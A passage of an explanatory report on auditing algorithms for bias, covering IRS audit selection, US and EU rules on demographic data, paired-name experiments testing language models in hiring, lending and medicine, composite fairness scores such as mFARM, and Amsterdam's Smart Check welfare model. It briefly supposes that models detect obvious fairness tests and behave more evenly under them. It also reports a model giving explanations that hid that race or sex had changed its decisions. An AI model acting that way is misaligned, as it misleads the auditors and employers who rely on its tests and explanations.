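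Changing the target would make the average audit more expensive. EITC returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93% of EITC audits, and each costs the IRS about $370 to audit, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the additional tax detected would far exceed the additional cost, but the IRS might have to do fewer audits in the short term.

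In a September 2023 letter to Congress, then IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel (2023) wrote that the agency's internal work had validated the study's general findings. He promised substantially fewer postal audits of refundable credits in the 2024 fiscal year. The agency had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and was testing two other ways of selecting EITC cases.

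A later letter published by the Treasury Department (2024) describes another change. The IRS used to take a fixed number of cases from some streams of returns, even though people who claim the EITC late in the season differ from those who file early. It now picks the most productive cases as the season goes on.

If the IRS halved its audits of claimants but selected them as before, fewer Black claimants would be audited, but they would still be 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely as others to face an audit. Werfel expected to need several months after the next filing season to determine what the IRS's changes to its audits had achieved.

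### Disability, income, language and migration status

Names and addresses are much less useful for measuring other kinds of disadvantage. Surnames barely predict disability, and most neighbourhoods contain both disabled and non-disabled people. Suppose disabled people make up 10% of one neighbourhood and 20% of another of the same size, and a benefits agency rejects 5% of claims in the first and 6% in the second. The weighted estimate of the gap between disabled and other claimants is 0.2 percentage points and the linear estimate is 10, so the true gap could be trivial or very large.

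Income is easier to study in tax data because every return reports it. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn et al., 2022) examines how the design of IRS audit models affects people at different incomes. One design choice is whether a model predicts that someone underreported tax or how much they underreported. A yes-or-no model treats a $200 mistake and a $50,000 one alike, and the choice changes how audits are distributed across incomes. Staffing also matters, because between 2010 and 2019 the IRS lost 25% to 40% of the examiners who carry out in-person audits, which it uses more for people with higher incomes.

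Reported income is an imperfect measure of class. A study that groups people by the income on their tax returns will count some well-off people who hide business income among the poor.

Language and migration status rarely appear in this research. Werfel mentions in his letter that dishonest tax preparers disproportionately serve people with limited English, which may lead to more audits, but he gives no audit rate for this group. Elzayn and colleagues included only returns with valid Social Security numbers, which excluded immigrants who file without one.

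### Collecting more data, or less

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids organisations to process data on ethnic origin or health unless an exception applies. The original 2024 text of the EU AI Act added a narrow exception that allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias. They could do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and they had to delete the sensitive data afterwards.

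In the United States, the dispute has centred on the EEO-1 report, which private employers with at least 100 workers and federal contractors with at least 50 must file. On 21 July 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose abolishing it (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The proposal also covers similar reports by unions, schools and state and local governments, and the related record-keeping rules. Public comments closed on 24 August, but no final rule had appeared by early December 2026, so the filing requirement remained in place.

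The EEOC gives both legal and practical reasons. US courts allow the government to classify people by race only if doing so is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The agency's preliminary view is that collecting data from every large employer, without any allegation of wrongdoing, may fail that test. It also argues that the reports may encourage employers to stereotype workers, or to discriminate to make their numbers look better. Brightmine's *EEO-1 Reporting Likely to End* (2026) gives the EEOC's estimate of the cost, nearly $275 million for employers and almost $4 million for the agency. The EEOC could still demand records when investigating a particular employer.

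Opponents reply that the reports help the agency decide where to look for discrimination. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that the EEOC receives more than 88,000 complaints a year and has used the data to set priorities and inform some investigations. A group of former officials, quoted in Bricker's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements*, argues that employers would also lose an early warning of possible discrimination in their industries.

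Relying on complaints is a particular problem for algorithmic decisions because a rejected applicant sees only their own rejection and cannot tell that a model passed other groups at a higher rate. The EEO-1 would not reveal this directly either, because it counts current workers rather than applicants and contains no scores. It mainly helps identify employers whose workforce looks unusual for their industry, so that someone can examine how they hire. Some states collect similar data. A Massachusetts reporting law took effect in 2025, one in Colorado will follow in July 2027, and California and Illinois require data on both demographics and pay.

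Collecting less data leaves less to leak or misuse, and people may have good reason not to tell an employer or a government about a disability or their migration status. Inferring such traits to measure disparities still depends on answers that people gave elsewhere. To infer race, Elzayn and colleagues used census data on surnames and mortgage application data on first names, and they needed voter records to show that their bounds were valid.

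An agency could limit the risk by adapting a safeguard from their study. Treasury economists matched taxpayers to voter records in a separate, secured computing environment and gave the rest of the team only anonymised results. The agency could ask a sample of people about race, disability or language under similar protection and keep the answers from the staff and software that decide their cases.

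## What do experiments on language models find?

Researchers who invent the applicants can assign each one a race instead of inferring it. They often test large language models (LLMs) this way. LLMs are systems such as ChatGPT that learn from huge amounts of text and respond to written instructions. In a paired-profile experiment, a researcher writes a résumé, loan application or patient description, makes a copy that differs only in a name or a stated attribute, and compares the model's answers to the two versions.

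### Changing only the name

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) adapts a method used to test human employers. It cites a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago in which résumés with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. The researchers asked language models whether to call each of two candidates with identical records, one with a white-sounding name and one with a Black-sounding name. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from May 2023, recommended calling only the candidate with the white-sounding name in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the candidate with the Black-sounding name in 443. It gave both candidates the same answer in all the other pairs. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points.

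Such an experiment shows whether the name changes the decision, without requiring records of who later repaid a loan or did a job well. It also avoids the problem of infra-marginality, because both profiles in a pair describe the same risk. For example, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) uses 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that match on features such as income and credit score.

Besides race and sex, a name may suggest a person's class, age or region. *AgentFairBench* (2026) warns that names in these tests are confounded with socioeconomic status, and that Hispanic names also suggest immigration status. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) found that real employers' response rates to 76 first names varied almost entirely with the race and sex the names suggested. Quirks of individual names are therefore unlikely to explain the employers' behaviour. The finding does not rule out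 class, since employers may associate most distinctively Black names with poverty.

Comparing two names can also miss an effect they share. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one Gemini model scored an underqualified candidate lower with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name.

Measured bias also depends on how a user's race is signalled. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent GPT-5.2 and two smaller models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or a direct statement, and measured how each signal changed the answers. The changes had a correlation of about 0.98 between Black and white users with the same type of signal, but only 0.66 between users of the same race with different types of signal.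 In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some signals suggested a bias in favour of Black users and others a bias against them. A test that uses only names is therefore weak evidence of how a model treats someone who writes in African American English.

### Two studies of race and sex together

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers that can be compared to measure how similar the texts are. They put different names on 554 résumés and compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. For each job description, they selected the most similar 10% of résumés and tested whether the groups were equally represented. They used three models, so each comparison had 27 tests, one for each model and occupation. The table uses the results in Wilson and Caliskan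 (2025), *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*.

| Groups compared | Tests favouring the first | No significant difference | Tests favouring the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 85.1% | 6.3% | 8.6% |
| Men and women | 51.9% | 37.0% | 11.1% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 18.5% | 14.8% |

Men did better than women overall, but Black men usually did worse than Black women. These percentages are shares of tests, so they do not show how large the gaps were.

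The result for race also depends on how common the names are. Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, roughly matching the groups' shares of the US population. Matching the frequencies differently could make most tests favour Black names instead. Some of the apparent racial preference may therefore be a preference for common names. Black applicants with rarer names would still be disadvantaged, but the remedy might be different.

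In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They assigned names, education, skills and experience at random.

| Compared with white men | Average score | Chance of scoring at least 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 percentage points |
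| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 percentage points |

A comparison by race alone would have shown Black candidates scoring only 0.07 points below white candidates on average, because higher scores for Black women largely cancelled lower scores for Black men. The gaps are small by the four-fifths rule. About 35% of candidates scored at least 80, so with subgroups of equal size, the impact ratio for Black men would be about 0.91, above the rule's threshold of 0.8.

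An and colleagues added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b in the version they published in 2025, and found differences of about one to three percentage points in the chance of being hired. The models favoured women, and many also penalised Black men. In their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers attribute the penalty to all five models in one place and to most of them in another.

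### Newer models

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white candidates over Black ones and men over women. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white candidates, and nine favoured Black candidates, with the largest gap, 3.0 percentage points, in Llama-3.1-8B. Ten of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap, at 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

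A common explanation for this reversal is post-training, the stage in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates, and suggested that efforts to correct bias had caused this. Testing the same model before and after post-training would check this explanation directly. The evidence for a change over time is also weak, because Gao and colleagues had only one model from 2023. They found that it favoured men, while An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women, so a model's age cannot explain all the disagreement. The two teams used different résumés and instructions, and one asked for a yes or no while the other asked for a score.

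Gao and colleagues created candidates of both sexes and both races but reported the race and sex gaps separately. Their averages could hide a pattern like the one An and colleagues found, with Black women ahead and Black men behind.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) studied subgroups in more detail. They tested 17 models in November 2026, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They presented the patient in each pain case as a white, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, either stating this directly or signalling it with a name. They then compared each subgroup with white men.

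Models often answer the same prompt differently, so Young and Matthews also measured how often this happens (the noise floor). If a model changes 10% of its decisions on identical prompts, a 10% change after a swap of names is not evidence of bias.

None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. On 50 cases written by a clinician, 237 of 238 comparisons of pain ratings ruled out an average difference of more than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioids were less conclusive. In a smaller study of four models and six cases, differences of about 20 percentage points remained possible.

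The choice of model mattered much more. The same white male patients received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings, although the clinical expert had recommended the lower dose in all 50 cases. Earlier researchers who tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on these cases had found significant differences between race and sex subgroups.

Other characteristics may matter more than race in current medical models. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency triage in which psychiatric history, homelessness and substance use led to harmful changes in patients' priority, while race, language and insurance status did not.

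### Rating, ranking and disguised tests

Results can also depend on whether a model judges people one at a time or side by side. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models requests for help with rent, medical bills or education. The requesters' names signalled four racial groups and two sexes. Models favoured minorities when rating requests individually but penalised some groups when ranking several together.

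Lukk also asked models to divide $10,000 among several people. In transparent tests, the requests were identical apart from the names, and the racial disparity was $36. In disguised tests, the requests also differed in other ways, but Lukk balanced names and circumstances across many prompts to separate their effects. The disparity in these tests was $121. One possible reason is that models detect obvious fairness tests and divide the money more evenly in response.

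Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the open-weight models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-397B. None of the 36 planned group comparisons was significant after correction. In hiring, the rating advantage for Black applicants was 0.047 points on a five-point scale, about half what Lukk found, and the gap in shortlisting was only 0.2 percentage points.

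The experiment also weakens the case that models hide a racial preference in transparent tests. The models always ranked four applications equally when only the racially associated names differed, and also when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. They may have done so simply because the applications had no relevant differences.

To test whether their method could detect bias, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities. The method measured a disparity of 0.50 rank positions as 0.48, but could not reliably detect disparities of 0.10 or less. Additional hiring data ruled out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest one in Lukk's study, but the lending and triage data could not.

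Small details of a test can affect results as much as race does. Applicants listed first gained an average of 0.11 rank positions. In one check, rewording the instructions appeared to lower Black applicants' scores by 0.32 points, but the groups had received different applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications, the difference was 0.01 points.

### Realistic hiring instructions

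Most of these experiments use short, simple prompts, whereas a real employer may describe the company, its culture and how selective it is. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether such details matter. They used real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names, and told the models not to discriminate.

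With simple prompts, this instruction kept racial gaps close to zero. After the researchers added Meta's name, a location and text from its careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 to 11 points. Asking the three commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. That test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet because the newer model rejected nearly everyone.

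Whenever significant gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates and women. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Models also favoured candidates who mentioned a historically Black college over those who mentioned a mostly white one, so deleting names from résumés might not solve the problem.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or sex. None of the model's explanations mentioned either. They contained only ordinary comments on the candidate's qualifications, so reading them would not have alerted an employer that race or sex had affected the decision.

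Karvonen and Marks then tried changing the models' internal calculations. As a model processes text, it represents the text as lists of numbers called activations. They compared average activations for different races and sexes to find a direction, u, associated with each attribute. For one attribute, they replaced each activation v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where u has length one, v·u measures how far v lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. Afterwards, every activation has the same value, b, along u. This reduced gaps to below 2.5 percentage points, at a cost of 0.1 to 3.7 points on a general knowledge test. The method requires access to a model's internals, which customers of most commercial models do not have.

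Given these results, Vohra and Ravikiran's newer study does not rule out larger gaps in a realistic hiring system, because it used minimal prompts. But Karvonen and Marks tested older models, omitted detailed job descriptions and did not study combinations of race and sex. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports little or no average bias between subgroups when models had a clear job description. Even so, a Nemotron model gave one surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

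Experiments also disagree because some cases leave more room for judgement than others. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (de Moura, 2026) collected 19,800 responses from 11 models. Differences by religious appearance, sex and race emerged when an incident's severity was ambiguous and largely disappeared when it was clear. An experiment of mostly clear cases could therefore make a model look fairer than it would be on ambiguous ones.

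### When groups need different answers

Paired-profile tests normally count any difference between groups as bias. That makes sense for two otherwise identical job applicants, but some questions require a model to recognise differences. If a shop bans headwear, for example, US law may require it to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. A model that treated both alike would give the shop bad advice and could lead it to reject a Muslim applicant.

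Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) use the term "difference awareness" for the ability to recognise such differences. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, they found that 32 of 37 existing fairness benchmarks for language models rewarded treating groups identically. Their own test has eight parts, each with 1,000 questions where the groups differ in a relevant way and 1,000 where they do not. Four parts concern facts, such as which religious groups could more reasonably seek asylum from a particular country. The other four depend on values, such as whether some people should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

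Let A be the number of questions in the first set where the model correctly identifies the relevant group, and W the number in the second set where it wrongly singles one out. The two scores are

difference awareness = A/1,000

contextual awareness = A/(A + W)

A model that always answers "no difference" scores 0 on difference awareness. A model that always singles out a group, and picks the correct group whenever there is one, scores 1 on difference awareness but 0.5 on contextual awareness. Random guessing scores about one-third on both.

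The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on popular fairness benchmarks but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models scored higher on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness.

Telling models to avoid bias usually lowered difference awareness, even on factual questions, though the asylum questions were an exception. A model might correctly say that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then deny it after receiving the instruction. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences made them more likely to single out groups when they should not.

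The drop on factual questions is the clearest evidence that pushing for identical treatment can make answers worse. The drop on value questions was larger but is easier to dispute, because one part of that set asks whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit particular groups, and someone who opposes such efforts would not consider "no difference" a wrong answer.

### From invented applicants to real ones

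An experiment that changes only names cannot detect harm that comes from the rest of the profile. Suppose a model rejects anyone with a two-year career break. It would treat identical résumés from a man and a woman alike, but it would reject more women than men if more women had taken time out to raise children. Similarly, the gaps in the pymetrics data arose from how people played games, so changing names would not reproduce them.

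Researchers also decide who applies, usually by creating equal numbers of equally qualified applicants from each group, whereas real groups may apply for different jobs or not apply at all. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used six models to simulate job seekers and rate their interest in advertisements. When the wording hinted at exclusion, the simulated Black women and men gave the lowest ratings, 6.80 and 6.78 out of 10. The study found no evidence of an interaction between race and sex. The ratings are model predictions of how people would respond, so they cannot show whether an advertisement would put off real applicants.

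The effect of a biased score also depends on whether an employer uses it as a strict cut-off, treats it as advice or ignores it. In a University of Washington experiment, 528 people chose between white, Black, Hispanic and Asian male candidates. They showed little bias on their own but followed the recommendations of a simulated AI system when it was biased. Human review may therefore do little to correct a model's errors.

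Finally, an average gap does not show whether the same people lose out repeatedly. Gao and colleagues created new candidates for each job posting, so their data cannot show systemic rejection.

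## How can an audit cover several kinds of harm at once?

Experiments on language models mostly measure whether a person's race or sex changes a score or a decision, but the process of reaching a decision can also harm people. Suppose a city approves 90% of welfare claims from both migrants and everyone else, but inspects the homes of half the migrant claimants and a tenth of the others. The impact ratio for approvals is 1.0, although a much larger share of migrants had an official in their home and waited longer for their money.

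*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms it found into five types. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) then collected 791 measures from 257 papers on AI ethics and matched each to one of these types.

| Type of harm | Examples | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Allocative | Loss of a job, a home, a benefit or income | 198 (25%) |
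| Quality of service | A product that works badly for some people or takes them more effort to use | 53 (7%) |
| Representational | Stereotypes, demeaning portrayal, leaving a group out | 104 (13%) |
| Interpersonal | Loss of privacy or control, harassment, worse health | 231 (29%) |
| Societal | Misinformation, damage to culture or democracy, pollution | 205 (26%) |

Selection rates capture only part of the first type. As an example of worse service, Shelby and colleagues cite a study that found speech recognition had word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. People often respond by changing how they talk, which takes effort. For demeaning portrayal, they cite Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that online searches for names common among Black people brought up a larger share of adverts containing the word "arrest". No one made a decision about the people with those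 names, so there was no selection rate to compare.

Investigations and appeals can cause several kinds of harm. A home visit invades privacy, collecting documents takes time, and people lose control over their affairs if they cannot contest a decision. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that audits should treat the burdens of investigation, delay, paperwork and appeal as part of a system's performance, because an agency can save money by shifting this work onto applicants.

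The 231 interpersonal measures cover this area less well than their number suggests. Of these, 107 are privacy measures, which mostly estimate how easily someone could identify people in a dataset or extract their details from a model, a different harm from an official reading a claimant's bank statements.

Rismani and colleagues also found that 87.5% of fairness measures apply only to the model or its output, and that only 27% of all measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. They found no case where researchers had traced a measurement of one component to harm that users experienced. They searched computing research up to early 2024, so they may have missed measures from fields such as public administration.

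### Building a profile

To cover several harms, an auditor of a welfare system could proceed as follows:

1. List the people affected, including applicants, current claimants, their children, and people who need help but never apply.
2. Choose the dimensions of disadvantage and the subgroups before looking at any results.
3. Follow the process from application form to appeal, as the Barcelona audit followed hiring, and note the possible harms at each stage.
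4. Choose a measure for each harm, such as weeks without money or the share of appeals that succeed, and state what result would be unacceptable.
5. Estimate each measure for each subgroup, with a margin of error.
6. Publish the results side by side as a profile, with blanks for the harms that nobody measured.

Some measures require surveys, because official records do not show how many hours a claimant spent looking for old bank statements. An audit of four harms across five stages and ten subgroups involves 200 comparisons, so the auditor should name a few main ones in advance to limit false discoveries.

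### How weights change the ranking

Suppose a city tries two screening systems, P and Q, on separate sets of applicants. The systems treat non-disabled applicants identically but differ in how they treat disabled applicants.

| | Non-disabled (P and Q) | Disabled (P) | Disabled (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible applicants refused | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| Eligible applicants investigated | 10% | 20% | 13% |
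| Average wait for a decision | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 4.8 weeks |

P is better on refusals, while Q is better on investigations and waiting. To combine the three measures into one score, the city needs a common scale, such as the percentage by which the figure for disabled applicants exceeds the figure for others. For refusals, investigations and waiting, in that order, the percentages are 20%, 100% and 50% for P, and 60%, 30% and 20% for Q.

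With equal weights, the average excess is 57% for P and 37% for Q, so Q looks fairer. If refusals get 70% of the weight and the other two harms get 15% each, the averages are 36.5% for P and 49.5% for Q, so P looks fairer. If the other two harms split the remaining weight equally, P looks fairer whenever refusals get more than 5/9 of the weight, or about 56%.

Equal weights are a value judgement too. On this scale, one more wrongful refusal per 100 eligible disabled applicants counts the same as two more needless investigations, or a 0.8-week rise in the average wait. The score also doesn't show how strong the evidence is for each difference. If each system had handled 500 eligible disabled applicants, Q's lead on investigations would be statistically significant, but P's lead on refusals would not.

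People who depend on benefits may want different weights from those who do not. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Respondents chose between waiting, for example, eight weeks for a human decision and getting a faster AI decision with a 5% to 30% higher risk of wrongful refusal (Max Planck Society, *Automatically disadvantaged?*, 2025). Claimants were less willing than others to accept the AI. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Only about 20% of the US sample received benefits, so weights based on the average answer would mainly reflect non-claimants' views.

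Wang, Hertzmann and Russakovsky (2024), in *Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness*, argue that different harms cannot be meaningfully averaged. Some blind people want image captions to mention a person's apparent gender, while some transgender and non-binary people object to software guessing it. Averaging a measure that rewards correct guesses with one that rewards not guessing would hide this conflict. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting separate measures. They accept that experts may rank systems for one well-understood use, provided the experts state which values they put first.

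Even with a profile, the city in the example still has to choose a system. If it chooses P, it is in effect giving refusals most of the weight, and others can use the profile to see and challenge that judgement.

### mFARM

*mFARM* (Adappanavar, Shailya and colleagues, 2025) introduced a composite score for language models that advise doctors. The researchers used hospital records to ask models two yes-or-no questions: whether an emergency patient needed immediate intervention, and whether an inpatient should receive opioid painkillers. Each case had a baseline version that left out race and sex, and 12 versions that described the patient as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and as male, female or intersex.

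The five metrics compare the probability that a model gives to "yes" across these versions.

| Metric (type of harm) | What it detects | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference (allocational) | Consistently higher or lower probabilities for a group | Share of cases where the group's probability is higher, minus the share where it is lower |
| Absolute deviation (stability) | Larger shifts from the baseline, in either direction, for one group than for others | The same calculation, applied to the size of the shifts |
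| Variance heterogeneity (stability) | More widely spread probabilities for some groups | (R − 1)/(R + 1), ignoring the sign, where R is the ratio of two variances |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov (latent) | A distribution of probabilities that differs from the baseline | Largest gap between the two cumulative distributions |
| Correlation difference (latent) | Shifts that grow or shrink as the baseline probability rises | Strength of the rank correlation |

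The score is calculated as follows:

1. For the first three metrics, an overall test checks whether the groups differ at all. The researchers use the Friedman test for the first two and Levene's test for the third. If the result is not significant, the metric scores 1.
2. If it is significant, further tests compare individual groups with the baseline, with other groups, or with both, and correct for the number of tests. The last two metrics go straight to comparisons with the baseline.
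3. Each set of comparisons C gets an unfairness value, U = (1/|C|) × Σ I(c) × s_c, where s_c is the effect size of comparison c, and I(c) is 1 if the comparison is significant and 0 otherwise. The metric scores 1 − U, using the average U if it has two sets of comparisons.
4. The mFARM score is the geometric mean of the five metric scores, meaning the fifth root of their product.

A second score, FAB (Fairness-Accuracy Balance), is the harmonic mean of mFARM and accuracy: 2 × accuracy × mFARM/(accuracy + mFARM). It penalises models that treat everyone alike only because they always give the same answer.

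The researchers tested four small open models before and after fine-tuning, which is extra training on the task. Fine-tuning improved accuracy for every model on both tasks, but mFARM rose in four of the eight cases and fell in the other four. The original models had mFARM scores between 0.47 and 0.92 with full records, but 0.33 or less when they saw only a patient's age and main complaint. Storing the models' numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 raised mFARM in all eight cases.

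The metrics can detect patterns that common ones miss. The fine-tuned BioMistral model scored 0.96 out of 1 for statistical parity on the opioid task but only 0.67 on mFARM. But that difference is hard to interpret because the effect size for mean difference ignores how large each shift is. If a model raised every Black patient's probability by 0.001, it could get the worst possible value in that comparison while hardly changing any decisions. The scoring also gives a perfect score when a test finds no significant difference, so a small sample can make a model look fair.

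Combining the metrics recreates the problem of a single number. These four models have almost the same mFARM score on the opioid task.

| | Mean difference | Absolute deviation | Correlation difference | mFARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLlama | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.674 |
| BioLlama, fine-tuned | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.672 |
| Qwen | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.669 |
| BioMistral, fine-tuned | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.670 |

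All four scored 1.00 on the other two metrics. The geometric means of these components range from 0.66 to 0.73 and do not exactly match the published totals, but either set of figures would hide the differences.

A geometric mean makes it harder for success on one metric to make up for failure on another, but it prevents this only when a metric scores zero. Adappanavar and colleagues chose it to prevent such compensation. Yet fine-tuning BioLlama lowered two of its scores and raised a third, and the published total barely changed. Metrics that every model passes also raise the total. Without its two perfect scores, the original BioLlama's geometric mean would be 0.54 instead of 0.69.

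Combining fairness and accuracy in one score can hide even more, including a drop in fairness. On the emergency task, fine-tuning cut Mistral's mFARM fairness score from 0.916 to 0.675 but raised its accuracy from 51% to 73%, so its FAB score, which combines the two, rose from 0.658 to 0.702.

The separate metric scores are therefore more informative than the total. But all five are based on the same output, the probability of "yes", so even together they don't measure waiting times, demeaning language or the chance to appeal.

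### Many scores for one model

A single metric can also give very different results for the same model, depending on how an auditor applies it. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) studied this in *One Model Many Scores* using multiverse analysis, a method from psychology that repeats an analysis with every combination of reasonable choices.

The researchers used US census survey data to build models that predicted which people on low incomes had public health insurance. Nine design decisions, such as whether to leave out race and where to set the cut-off, produced 61,440 combinations. For each, they calculated the equalised odds difference between racial groups, which is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. It ranged from 0, meaning equal rates, to 1, the largest possible gap. Models with similar overall performance often had very different fairness results.

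The researchers then kept each model fixed and evaluated it in 28 ways. They compared racial groups separately or combined all minorities, included or left out some small groups, and used the full test data or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles residents or US citizens. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest results were at least 0.9 apart. One model with a typical amount of variation had a difference of 0.638 in the original evaluation and 0 in another. A developer could therefore make an unfair model look fair without changing its predictions.

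Very small groups probably explain some of this range, since the smallest racial group made up only about 0.01% of the data. Some of the 28 evaluations are also harder to defend than others. A test on San Francisco residents is a poor guide to a system meant for the whole country, and Simson and colleagues strongly discourage leaving out small groups. An auditor should therefore choose and justify a main evaluation in advance, then show how much the result changes under reasonable alternatives.

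Trying every combination takes a lot of computing, but a random 1% of the design combinations was enough to identify the most influential decisions.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam spent years developing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications to investigate. The city gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests and gave them the totals.

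Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the process that the city wanted to improve. Caseworkers refer suspicious applications to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit homes unannounced. These investigations can delay payments that people urgently need, and more than half find no wrongdoing.

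Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworkers' first screening and reduce both investigations and bias. It learned from 3,400 past investigations and scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets, previous benefits and number of recorded addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* describes a procedure in which one employee would check each flagged application, a second would investigate and a third would make the final decision.

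Amsterdam aimed for its welfare fraud model to wrongly flag the same share of each group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares this measure with three others for the first version of the model.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
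| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants in the data were labelled as needing investigation. Those labels depended on officials' judgement, which the city admitted was subjective.

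The first model also wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities at nearly twice the rate of those with Western ones, and men 14% more often than women. Caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Among people who had needed investigation, it gave those with non-Western nationalities less weight and those with Western nationalities more. It did the reverse among people who had not needed investigation. The model then wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the disadvantage for full-time parents, a group the city had not examined in its bias analysis.

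The strongest objections came from the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory group that included welfare recipients and advocates. Its criticism led the city to drop age and use fewer variables. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project, arguing that it affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Equalizing error rates could not resolve this objection, which was about whether the city should profile applicants at all.

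Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality might still leave migrant women worse off. The totals the city gave Lighthouse Reports covered sex, age, citizenship and parenthood one at a time, so they cannot show whether he was right.

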